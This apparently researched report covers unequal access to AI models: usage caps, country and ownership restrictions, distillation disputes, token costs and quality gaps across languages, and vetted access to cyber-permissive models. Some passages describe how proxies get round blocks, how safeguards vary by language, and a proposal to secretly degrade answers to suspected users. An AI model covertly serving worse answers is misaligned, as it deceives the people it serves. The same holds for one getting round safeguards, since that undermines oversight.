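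More agents don't always produce more finished work, either. Sharp and colleagues cite research where several limited agents outperformed a stronger one, especially when they differed from each other, and other research where the gains fell sharply because the agents were too alike. The programmer also has to check what the agents produce. If checking one agent's daily output takes two hours, four agents fill an eight-hour workday and a fifth adds nothing. So the 108 days on the $100 plan are worth most to companies with staff or automatic tests to do the checking.

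### The capability overhang

Many subscribers use far less than their plans allow. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. To measure it, OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens ChatGPT produced for each active Plus subscriber in a month, then compared the subscriber at the 95th percentile with the median subscriber. The heavy user used seven times as many reasoning tokens in total and almost three times as many per message, so heavy users both sent more messages and asked for more reasoning in each.

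OpenAI made the same count by country for the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users. Reasoning use per Plus subscriber was three times as high in leading countries as in lagging ones. Because this measure is per subscriber rather than per resident, a country where a few thousand engineers subscribe can rank above one where millions of people use ChatGPT for everyday questions.

OpenAI compared only people on the same plan, which removed the most obvious effect of price, but price still influences who subscribes. OpenAI acknowledges that people who pay $20 a month in poorer countries may be unusually intensive users. That could explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. For the same reason, the threefold figure can't show how far poor countries in general lag behind rich ones.

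Usage limits probably make the sevenfold figure smaller as well. A cap restricts only the heaviest users, and those who need much more can move to a Pro plan and drop out of the sample. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber. Employees may have looser limits, but they also know the product well and do work that suits it.

Skill and need are harder to separate. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 14 percent had never used reasoning and 19 percent had never used data analysis. Their employers pay, so price can't explain this, but some may not have known about the tools and others may not have needed them. Need clearly matters when comparing countries. Singapore's users sent more than three times as many coding messages per person as users in a typical country, whereas for information and creative media the leading countries were only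 46 percent ahead. A country with many programmers will use more reasoning even if people in other countries are equally skilled.

The report therefore shows that use is very uneven, but it doesn't measure how much benefit people are missing. A subscriber who wants recipes and holiday plans may already get everything they need from a few reasoning tokens. OpenAI also has an interest in treating low use as a problem, since the report promotes its partnerships with governments. A better test would be to raise the limits for some randomly chosen subscribers, teach others to use the advanced tools, and compare how much useful work each group completed.

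### Who the caps affect most

Developers have good reason to cap use, because a subscription brings in a fixed amount while every request occupies expensive chips. Suppose 95 of 100 subscribers use one unit of computation a month and the other five, who run agents all day, use 50 units each. Those five account for 72 percent of the total and more than triple the average cost of serving a subscriber. Without a cap, the developer would have to charge everyone more or lose money on its heaviest users.

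Agents have made this problem worse. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run outside agents such as OpenClaw on their ordinary allowance and sent them to the API, which raised their monthly costs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In July, it took Fable 5 out of the Pro allowance and gave subscribers a one-time $100 credit. The company acknowledged that demand for the model had been hard to manage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

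Short limits also spread demand over the day, so a developer needs fewer chips for the busiest hours. Mendes reports in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, gave this reason when OpenAI restored the five-hour limit on Plus in August 2026. Sottiaux added that new users had been accidentally using up a whole week's allowance at once. Caps also limit how much a person can do by reselling an account or using it to extract data automatically.

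But people who pay more can avoid most of these limits. OpenAI did not restore the five-hour limit on its $100 and $200 plans, and it sells some Plus and Pro subscribers an instant reset when they reach their limit. Extra allowances also tend to go to paying customers. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* gave subscribers 50 percent more weekly use of its coding agent but excluded the free plan.

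Charging heavy users more is reasonable when they cost more to serve, and the money can help pay for free access. A limit that stays just as tight when chips are idle is harder to justify, because relaxing it at quiet times would cost the developer little. Letting free users buy small amounts of extra usage would also help. Anthropic doesn't sell extra usage to people on its free plan, so a student who runs out the night before an exam and has $2 to spend must wait for the limit to reset or find $20 for a subscription.

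## Checking where a model is offered and to whom

Prices and usage caps matter only to people a developer accepts as customers, and developers decide that largely by location. They publish lists of supported countries, then use phone numbers, bank cards and company ownership to check whether a customer is from one of those countries.

### Reading the terms

The place to start is the list of supported countries for the specific product, because someone may be able to chat with a model but not build software on it. OpenAI keeps separate lists for ChatGPT and its API. Google lists the countries where developers can use the Gemini API and suggests that developers elsewhere try Vertex AI, its business cloud service. The Gemini app has been available more widely, in over 230 countries and territories by Google's count when it ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024.

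OpenAI doesn't publish a list of places it excludes from its API, so a country is unsupported if it is missing from the list of supported ones. A listed country may be only partly covered. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions".

Developers then check the individual user. In 2025, Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* required users to be physically in a supported location and to log in with a phone number from one. Anthropic also told customers to make sure their billing address matched their payment method's country of origin. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company will block anyone who uses a payment method from an unsupported country, and that travellers may lose access while abroad.

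Kenya is on all three companies' lists, but Ethiopia is missing from Anthropic's. An Ethiopian accountant who works in Nairobi, for example, can use ChatGPT in both countries with an Ethiopian card. To use Claude, the accountant needs a Kenyan phone number and probably a Kenyan card, and can't use it while visiting Ethiopia.

A business also has to check where its own customers are. OpenAI's rules cover "offering access" as well as direct use, so a Kenyan tutoring company that builds on the API can't serve pupils in Cuba. Buying the model from a cloud provider may not avoid such limits. Anthropic (2024) restricted customers on Google's cloud, and their users, to the countries that Anthropic supported.

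### How many people live in unsupported places

The table combines lists from between April and June 2026 with rounded UN population estimates for 2024. The Claude row comes from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*

| Service | Places left out | People | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela | 1.76 billion | 22% |
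| Gemini API | The same places except Venezuela, plus Afghanistan and Myanmar | 1.83 billion | 22% |
| Claude | The same places as ChatGPT, plus Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen | 2.27 billion | 28% |

The totals ignore small places that a list doesn't name. Cyprus, for example, is missing from the ChatGPT list, possibly by mistake.

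Mainland China accounts for 1.42 billion people in every row. The Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT, so most people there still could not open it if OpenAI dropped its own restriction. Without mainland China, the totals fall to about 340 million for ChatGPT, 410 million for the Gemini API and 850 million for Claude. The companies therefore differ much more than they appear to from the percentages.

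US law can't account for all of that difference. OpenAI is subject to the same law as Anthropic and serves all thirteen extra countries that Anthropic leaves out, while Google offers its API in Venezuela. The lists don't include reasons for individual countries. Most of the thirteen are poor or at war, so Anthropic may have decided that screening customers there for sanctions and fraud would cost more than those customers would bring in.

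Even 850 million overstates how many people a company's decision keeps from using a model today, because most people in Ethiopia and DR Congo are not online. A better estimate would count only internet users and exclude countries whose own governments block the service.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company that can set up a subsidiary abroad can easily avoid a country list. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred companies whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. OpenAI's and Google's country pages have no comparable ownership test, though sanctions and other terms can still exclude particular companies.

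Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software company in Kenya. Multiplying the shares gives 36 percent, which is below the 50 percent threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the Kenyan company, so the broader wording about control would probably exclude the Kenyan company. The 50 percent test depends on where the owners have their headquarters, not on anyone's nationality, so it wouldn't exclude a company in Canada that a Chinese citizen founded and owns.

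Anthropic gave three reasons for the rule. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when their staff abroad would rather not. The companies' subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving the military. They could also use it to train competing models.

There is some evidence for the military concern. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. This shows that the risk is real, but also that country restrictions had not stopped those researchers from getting the models' outputs.

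Ownership is a crude test of who poses such a risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, all of which develop AI. But as written, the rule also covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish company majority-owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely. Exempting companies that accept audits or keep their data out of their owner's reach would let Anthropic serve more harmless customers, though it would have to check each one.

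Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its models from rivals, and its announcement mentions competition. Still, an executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so it seems unlikely that the company adopted it just for publicity.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains a new model to produce similar text. The new model learns from worked solutions that would have cost much more to create otherwise. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models.

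On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They reportedly gained access through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

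At the current price of Claude Fable 5.2, a billion output tokens cost $40,000 and ten billion cost $400,000. That is too little to deter a company training a frontier model from distillation, so developers who want to stop it have to identify the customer or notice unusual patterns of use.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". Their evidence is uneven. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1, so those two models could have contributed only to later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

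In July talks with the US, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The American agencies agree that it can be legitimate. The two governments disagree about whether a company may train on outputs it obtained by breaking the seller's terms, and about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better, because the number of tokens a company extracted doesn't show how much its model improved.

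The countermeasures could also affect ordinary customers. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Suppose 1,000 of a million new accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers. If the developer degraded the answers to every flagged account, it would create a worse tier whose members didn't know they were in it. Suspending an account and allowing an appeal would be fairer, although real distillers would then know they had been caught.

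### Late features in the European Union

People in the European Union can use all three companies' models, but they have often waited longer for new products. Anthropic opened its Claude website to the United States and Britain in July 2023 and to the EU in May 2024. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU, Britain or Switzerland until the end of February 2025.

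Regulation explains some of these delays. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, after Ireland's data protection authority said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there a month later with extra privacy controls. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, so companies have reason to be cautious even when a product might well be legal.

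But the law applied equally to OpenAI, which offered ChatGPT in the EU throughout the ten months when Claude's website was unavailable there. Britain had kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU and still got Claude at once. There were gaps outside Europe too. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* reported that Claude had reached 95 countries without opening in Canada, where Bard was also missing but ChatGPT was available. Regulation adds to the work of entering a market, and each company decides whether to do that work immediately or start elsewhere.

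The countries a company leaves out can help identify why a launch was delayed. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply in Britain or Switzerland, so it can't explain why Sora was late there. Privacy law is a more plausible cause, because the EU, Britain and Switzerland have similar rules. Other useful evidence is whether competitors launched a similar feature on time and whether the company changed its product before the delayed launch, as Google did with Bard.

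### What happens when a country is blocked

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI cut off access in the country for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

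The fall was large but covers only two days, and a later version of the study found a more complicated effect. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) followed more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The Italian evidence is therefore a much better guide to how quickly people get around a block than to how much it harms their work.

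Scientists have also got round longer blocks. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to the abstracts of scientific preprints. They estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of preprints by August 2023, and found that use was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer it, including China and Russia. The pattern remained when they compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, which suggests that demand for help with English does not fully explain it.

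Scientists can get around a block more easily than most people because they often have technical skills and colleagues abroad, and nobody checks whether they used a model to polish an abstract. A hospital or bank would find it harder, because its lawyers read the terms and it can't build a service on an account that the developer may close at any time. Someone without a foreign card or phone number can pay a proxy service, but its operator may be able to read everything they send.

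Getting round a block has a mostly fixed cost, which favours people who use a model heavily. It is worth doing if

n × v > F

where n is the number of requests, v is the value of each one and F is the cost of setting up and maintaining a way in. Suppose F is $60 a year and each request is worth 5 cents. A student who would send 600 requests gains only $30 and gives up. A company that wants a million requests for distillation gains $50,000, so it would go ahead even if its costs were hundreds of times higher.

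A country block can exclude a student while missing the company it was meant to stop. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a US congressional investigation that found Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after American developers tightened their controls. Blocks still make large-scale extraction slower and more expensive, but developers also need to watch how accounts behave, not just where they are.

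### Open-weight models as a substitute

People who can't get round a block can use open-weight models instead, and many of the best are Chinese. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. An Ethiopian developer who can't sign up for Claude can download Qwen or DeepSeek, and nobody can later withdraw the copy.

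The strongest open-weight models now need even more hardware than Llama 3.1 405B did. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would require 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $25,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost $450,000. Most blocked users would have to choose a smaller model or pay a company to host a large one, and that company may have its own limits on which countries it serves.

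Open-weight models also appeal to governments that worry about losing access, as American allies did in June 2026 when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open-weight models as insurance, along with negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing, but warns that they are more politically exposed than commonly assumed. The distillation dispute suggests one reason. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, some of Fable's abilities have reached people whom Anthropic excludes, and the US government has a motive to press other countries not to use Kimi K3.

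RUSI argues that American restrictions will push developing countries towards Chinese models. That is plausible, but the popularity of those models doesn't prove it, because they are also free and easy to adapt. Singapore's national AI program, for example, builds on the Chinese model Qwen, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer their models there.

How well these models replace the best closed ones depends on the task. A model a few months behind the frontier can probably draft a referral letter just as well, but security work may be different. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large US organisations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's location and ownership rules excluded. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws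 they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms. Chinese firms could use DeepSeek and Qwen but showed no comparable increase. People outside China also use products from firms such as Lenovo and Huawei, so they too may be harmed if flaws in those products go unfound.

The study can't isolate the effect of the ownership rule. Anthropic initially offered the model to only a small group of organisations, so most Chinese firms would have lacked access even without the rule. Mosk also notes that the two groups operate under different disclosure rules, though Chinese firms' disclosure practices showed no sign of changing around the launch.

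## Measuring what speakers of different languages receive

An Odia speaker and an English speaker can use the same model at the same price per token, but the same text costs more to process in Odia because it takes up more tokens. The model may also give worse answers in Odia. Cost and answer quality need to be measured separately, because a language can do badly on one and fairly well on the other.

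### The token premium

A tokenizer is the software that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Its developer builds it from a large sample of text, giving common sequences of characters their own tokens. Because most of the sample is usually English, a common English word often becomes one token, while a word in a rarer script may break into single letters or even smaller pieces. The token premium measures the difference:

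token premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English for the same text

If a paragraph takes 100 tokens in English and its translation takes 300, the premium is 3. Developers charge the same price per token in every language, so the API bill also triples. The clinic that would pay about $14 a month for GPT-6 Sol in English would pay about $42 in the other language.

A premium of 3 also cuts usable context to a third. A model with room for a million tokens could hold only as much text as fits in 333,000 tokens in English. Token-based limits run out three times as fast, so the tutoring service with a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute could answer about 30 questions a minute instead of 90. If 300 pupils asked at once, the last would wait almost ten minutes. Each answer would take about three times as long to generate.

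Chat subscribers avoid some of these costs. A cap on messages allows the same number in any language, and ChatGPT's free text chats are unlimited. API customers can also pay less than the full premium if part of each request stays in English, such as a company's standing instructions to the model. The bill then rises by a factor of

s + (1 − s) × P

where P is the premium and s is the share of the original tokens that stay in English. If half of them do, a premium of 3 only doubles the bill.

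### How much the premium varies

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens in professional translations of the same 1,997 English news sentences. Claude's tokenizer isn't public, so Serval used Anthropic's token-counting service and covered only French and Chinese.

| Tokenizer | French | Chinese (simplified) | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
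| Claude, generation 5 | 1.45 | 1.15 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Google Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| Mistral | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, needs 2.4 times as many tokens as English with one tokenizer and 14 times as many with another, so much of the gap comes from the developer's choices. The choice of tokenizer also affects people who use open-weight models because they can't get a closed one. A Hindi speaker who switches from GPT-5 to Qwen3 needs almost three times as many tokens for the same text. Someone who runs Qwen3 on their own computer pays nothing per token, but the extra tokens take more memory and time. Gemma 3, which is also open-weight, would be a better choice on this measure.

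Newer tokenizers have helped most large languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-4 with the one it used from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The premium fell from 4.78 to 1.57 for Hindi and from 5.90 to 1.72 for Bengali. Odia's premium fell from 12.48 but was still 5.01. The premium for Santali, a language of eastern India with its own script, rose slightly, from 12.76 to 13.72.

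With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi speakers could avoid most of the premium by typing in Latin letters, which took 40 percent as many tokens as Devanagari, the usual script. With the newer tokenizer, Latin letters take 8 percent more tokens than Devanagari.

A tokenizer from the Indian company Sarvam brings Odia down to 1.43. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer service bot handling 100,000 chats. On GPT-4o, the bot would cost about ₹57,000 in English and ₹284,000 in Odia, while on Sarvam's 105B model it would cost ₹5,100 in Odia. Most of that saving comes from Sarvam's lower price per token, and the comparison doesn't account for answer quality.

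The token premium also multiplies the income gap. At the same dollar price, a token costs about 32 times as large a share of average income in India as in the United States. If the tokenizer needs five times as many tokens for Odia as for English, the same document costs about 160 times as large a share.

### Mistakes to avoid when comparing costs

A model with a low premium can still produce a high bill. Claude's premium for French is close to OpenAI's, but its tokenizer splits all text into more tokens. Serval's English sentences took 84,000 tokens with Claude and about 52,000 with OpenAI's tokenizer, and the French translation took about 70 percent more tokens with Claude than with OpenAI's. The same document can therefore cost very different amounts on two models with the same price per token. The safest method is to run a real document through each model and compare the bills.

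Studies also define the premium in different ways. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides tokens per word in each language by tokens per word in English. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the ratio is 1.54 for Swahili, 1.85 for Yoruba and 7.36 for Amharic. These figures aren't comparable with the table above, because languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing.

For example, a text might have 100 words and 120 tokens in English, and 60 words and 240 tokens in translation. The translation has twice as many tokens, so the premium is 2. But it has 4 tokens per word against 1.2 in English, a ratio of 3.3. Somide's method still works for comparing two tokenizers on the same language, since the word count doesn't change. The Amharic figure is 2.47 with Gemma 4's tokenizer, about a third of the figure with GPT-5's.

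Long conversations can raise the cost further. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated an agent that rereads its whole history at every turn, without caching. The French version passed the threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those points, each turn cost 2.8 times as much in French, although French used 1.41 times as many tokens.

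### How much quality falls

Translation tests show the largest gaps in quality. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), 53 models translated the same English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three of the smaller models also scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. Their average scores correlated fairly well with those of three professional linguists (0.78 over 300 examples).

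On the hardest 50 sentences, the models averaged 0.88 for German, 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. A score of 0.88 means that little more than a nuance was lost, while 0.29 means that a substantial part of the meaning was missing or wrong. A clinic could not safely use a model that scores this low to write discharge instructions.

Those averages include models from as early as 2024, and newer ones do much better. The best recent models score about 0.74 on the ten languages with the least training text, compared with about 0.33 for the earliest models. But recent models overall average 0.85 on the languages with the most text, so even the best ones lose more meaning in a language like Fijian than a typical recent model does in German.

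The main reason seems to be a shortage of text. Scores closely followed each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares. Burkert and colleagues suggest that being an official EU language helped, since that status brings institutional investment and carefully translated documents.

Knowledge tests show smaller gaps. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 87 percent in Japanese and 85 percent in English on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. According to a commenter's summary in the Hacker News thread *System Card*, Claude Fable 5 scored 92.9 percent on MILU, a knowledge test in Indian languages. But a high average can hide a low score in one language. A model that scored 96 percent in ten languages and 62 percent in an eleventh would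 still average 92.9 percent.

A model can also score about the same in two languages while getting different questions right. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave models 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. The difference in accuracy ranged from 0.2 points in favour of Persian, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 2.5 points in favour of English, for Grok 4. Yet each model got between 13.6 and 19.6 percent of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Language explains only part of this, because models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice.

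African languages have had larger gaps, but many of the published results are for older models. In *AfroBench* (2023), GPT-4o scored more than 25 points higher in English than it averaged across 14 African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1 and still found English ahead. Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic as in English, even though Amharic has a high token premium. The models had much more difficulty translating into African languages.

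Agents also do worse in languages other than English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated tasks involving apps such as email and calendars into ten languages and gave seven agents three attempts at each task. Success rates were 8.8 percentage points lower than in English for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 points lower for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 points lower for the weakest agent.

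Some of the most serious mistakes came from grammatical information lost in translation. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often don't mark whether a noun is singular or plural, so an agent told to delete "the email" might delete several when the instruction is translated from English. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55 percent of that gap to the agents, 35 percent to faulty translations and 10 percent to the system that graded the results. If that split held for every agent, the losses due to the agents would be about 5 to 10 points.

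### What translated tests miss

Translation errors can make tests overstate a gap between languages, but translated tests more often understate it. Many consist of multiple-choice questions translated from English. The model only has to recognise the right answer, whereas a user needs it to write clearly. Burkert and colleagues point out that a model can recall a fact without a good command of the language's grammar.

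To test grammar directly, researchers had linguists write sentences with errors specific to each language and kept the ones that models found hardest. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On more ordinary errors, a sample of the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. A teacher could therefore use a good model to catch common mistakes but shouldn't trust it to approve a textbook.

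Translated tests also keep the subjects of the originals. A test written for American students may ask about American law or history but not about land disputes in Malawi or which local crops survive a drought. Professional translations are tidier than the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type. The languages with the least support may be missing from the results altogether because nobody has translated the test into them.

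Speech needs its own tests because many African languages are mainly spoken, and people who speak one at home may have learned to read in English or French. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) therefore combines cultural questions with audio and tests seven models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* explains that a text-only chatbot would miss how most speakers would use it. Good results on written Swahili are weak evidence that a farmer can ask a question aloud and understand the reply.

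Safety needs separate tests too. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models respond differently to harmful requests in different languages, and that some models vary more than others. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English can't assume they work equally well in Hausa or Xhosa.

### Whether language holds back adoption

People have less reason to use a model that works badly in their language. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the dominant languages have little online text.

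*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) groups 147 countries and economies by dominant language and compares Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. The average was 9.9 percent in countries with low-resource languages and 21.3 percent elsewhere. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers estimated that language lowered use by 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of the actual level in the low-resource-language countries. Most of the 11.4-point gap therefore has other explanations.

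Even the smaller estimate is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 38 percent of the actual level, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just include zero. The adjustments also leave out education and literacy, which could affect both how much people write online and whether they use AI. They also don't account for where companies offer their models. For example, Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Ethiopia, Afghanistan or Myanmar, which all count as low-resource countries.

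Assigning each country a single dominant language could also hide part of the effect. Chad and DR Congo count as high-resource-language countries, although many people there don't speak French well. If language keeps those people from using AI, the study counts them in the wrong group and makes the gap look smaller.

If poor quality were holding people back, use should rise as models improve. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43 percent in South Korea, 36 percent in Thailand and 34 percent in Japan, compared with about 18 percent worldwide. Microsoft believes better performance in local languages was one of the main causes, and notes that use surged in South Korea after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

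The timing fits, but many other things changed at the same time. Microsoft also mentions smartphones, image and voice features, and new national policies in Japan. Its list of the fastest-growing countries includes El Salvador, where people speak Spanish, and Russia and Belarus, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Models already worked well in Spanish and Russian, so better language support is unlikely to explain the growth there.

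Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between 2024 and 2025, even though newer models were better at low-resource languages. This counts slightly against the theory, but one year is short and their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful change. In Laos, one of Microsoft's original examples of low use, usage has since grown by 31 percent.

Language probably reduces adoption, but by less than low income and poor infrastructure do. A comparison within one country would be more convincing. Hindi and Odia speakers in India face the same list prices and national laws, so researchers could look for a new model that improved much more in Odia than in Hindi and check whether use then grew faster among Odia speakers. They would have to account for differences in income and schooling, and for people who already use AI in English.

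### ChatGPT's non-English majority

More than half of active ChatGPT users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI. The most common are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had increased their share of users the most since July 2023. So millions of people are using ChatGPT in languages with much less online text than English.

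A bare majority of non-English users could still leave other languages underrepresented, because only about 1.5 billion people, less than a fifth of the world, speak English as a first or second language. The three most common languages also have far more training text than Fijian or Odia, and the rapid growth in Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese may partly reflect low starting points.

OpenAI's data cover only adults and, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, exclude Codex and the products for large companies and education. The mix of languages people use at work could be quite different.

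Counting users by language also misses those who switch. A Nigerian who would rather write in Yoruba but gets better answers in English counts as an English user, just like someone who prefers English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) notes that few studies have examined which languages people use with major AI products in everyday life. Comparing the language users say they prefer with the one they use would help show how many have switched because of the model's weaknesses.

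## Vetting users for restricted models

ChatGPT or Claude may refuse to help a security engineer even if the engineer lives in a supported country, writes in English and pays for the best plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that requests from defenders and attackers often look the same. Developers therefore check who is asking before they relax a model's safeguards.

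OpenAI started by letting individuals and teams apply, while Anthropic picked a few dozen institutions. By December 2026, each company had adopted much of the other's approach.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its program on 5 February 2026. It expected its classifiers, which scan requests for signs of an attack, to interrupt some legitimate security work. Users who verified their identity would have fewer interruptions, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only tier. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

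In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company's Trusted Access program would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but did not say how many had already been approved. Individuals verified their identity on a ChatGPT web page, and companies applied through their OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). Users who gave more proof that they worked in cyber defense could request higher tiers. The highest included GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could look for flaws in compiled software without its source code.

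OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how the access levels differed in May. The user asked for a working exploit, which is code for breaking in through a flaw. The flaw was a known one in a common tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused or offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a practice server. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so approved users mainly gained fewer refusals.

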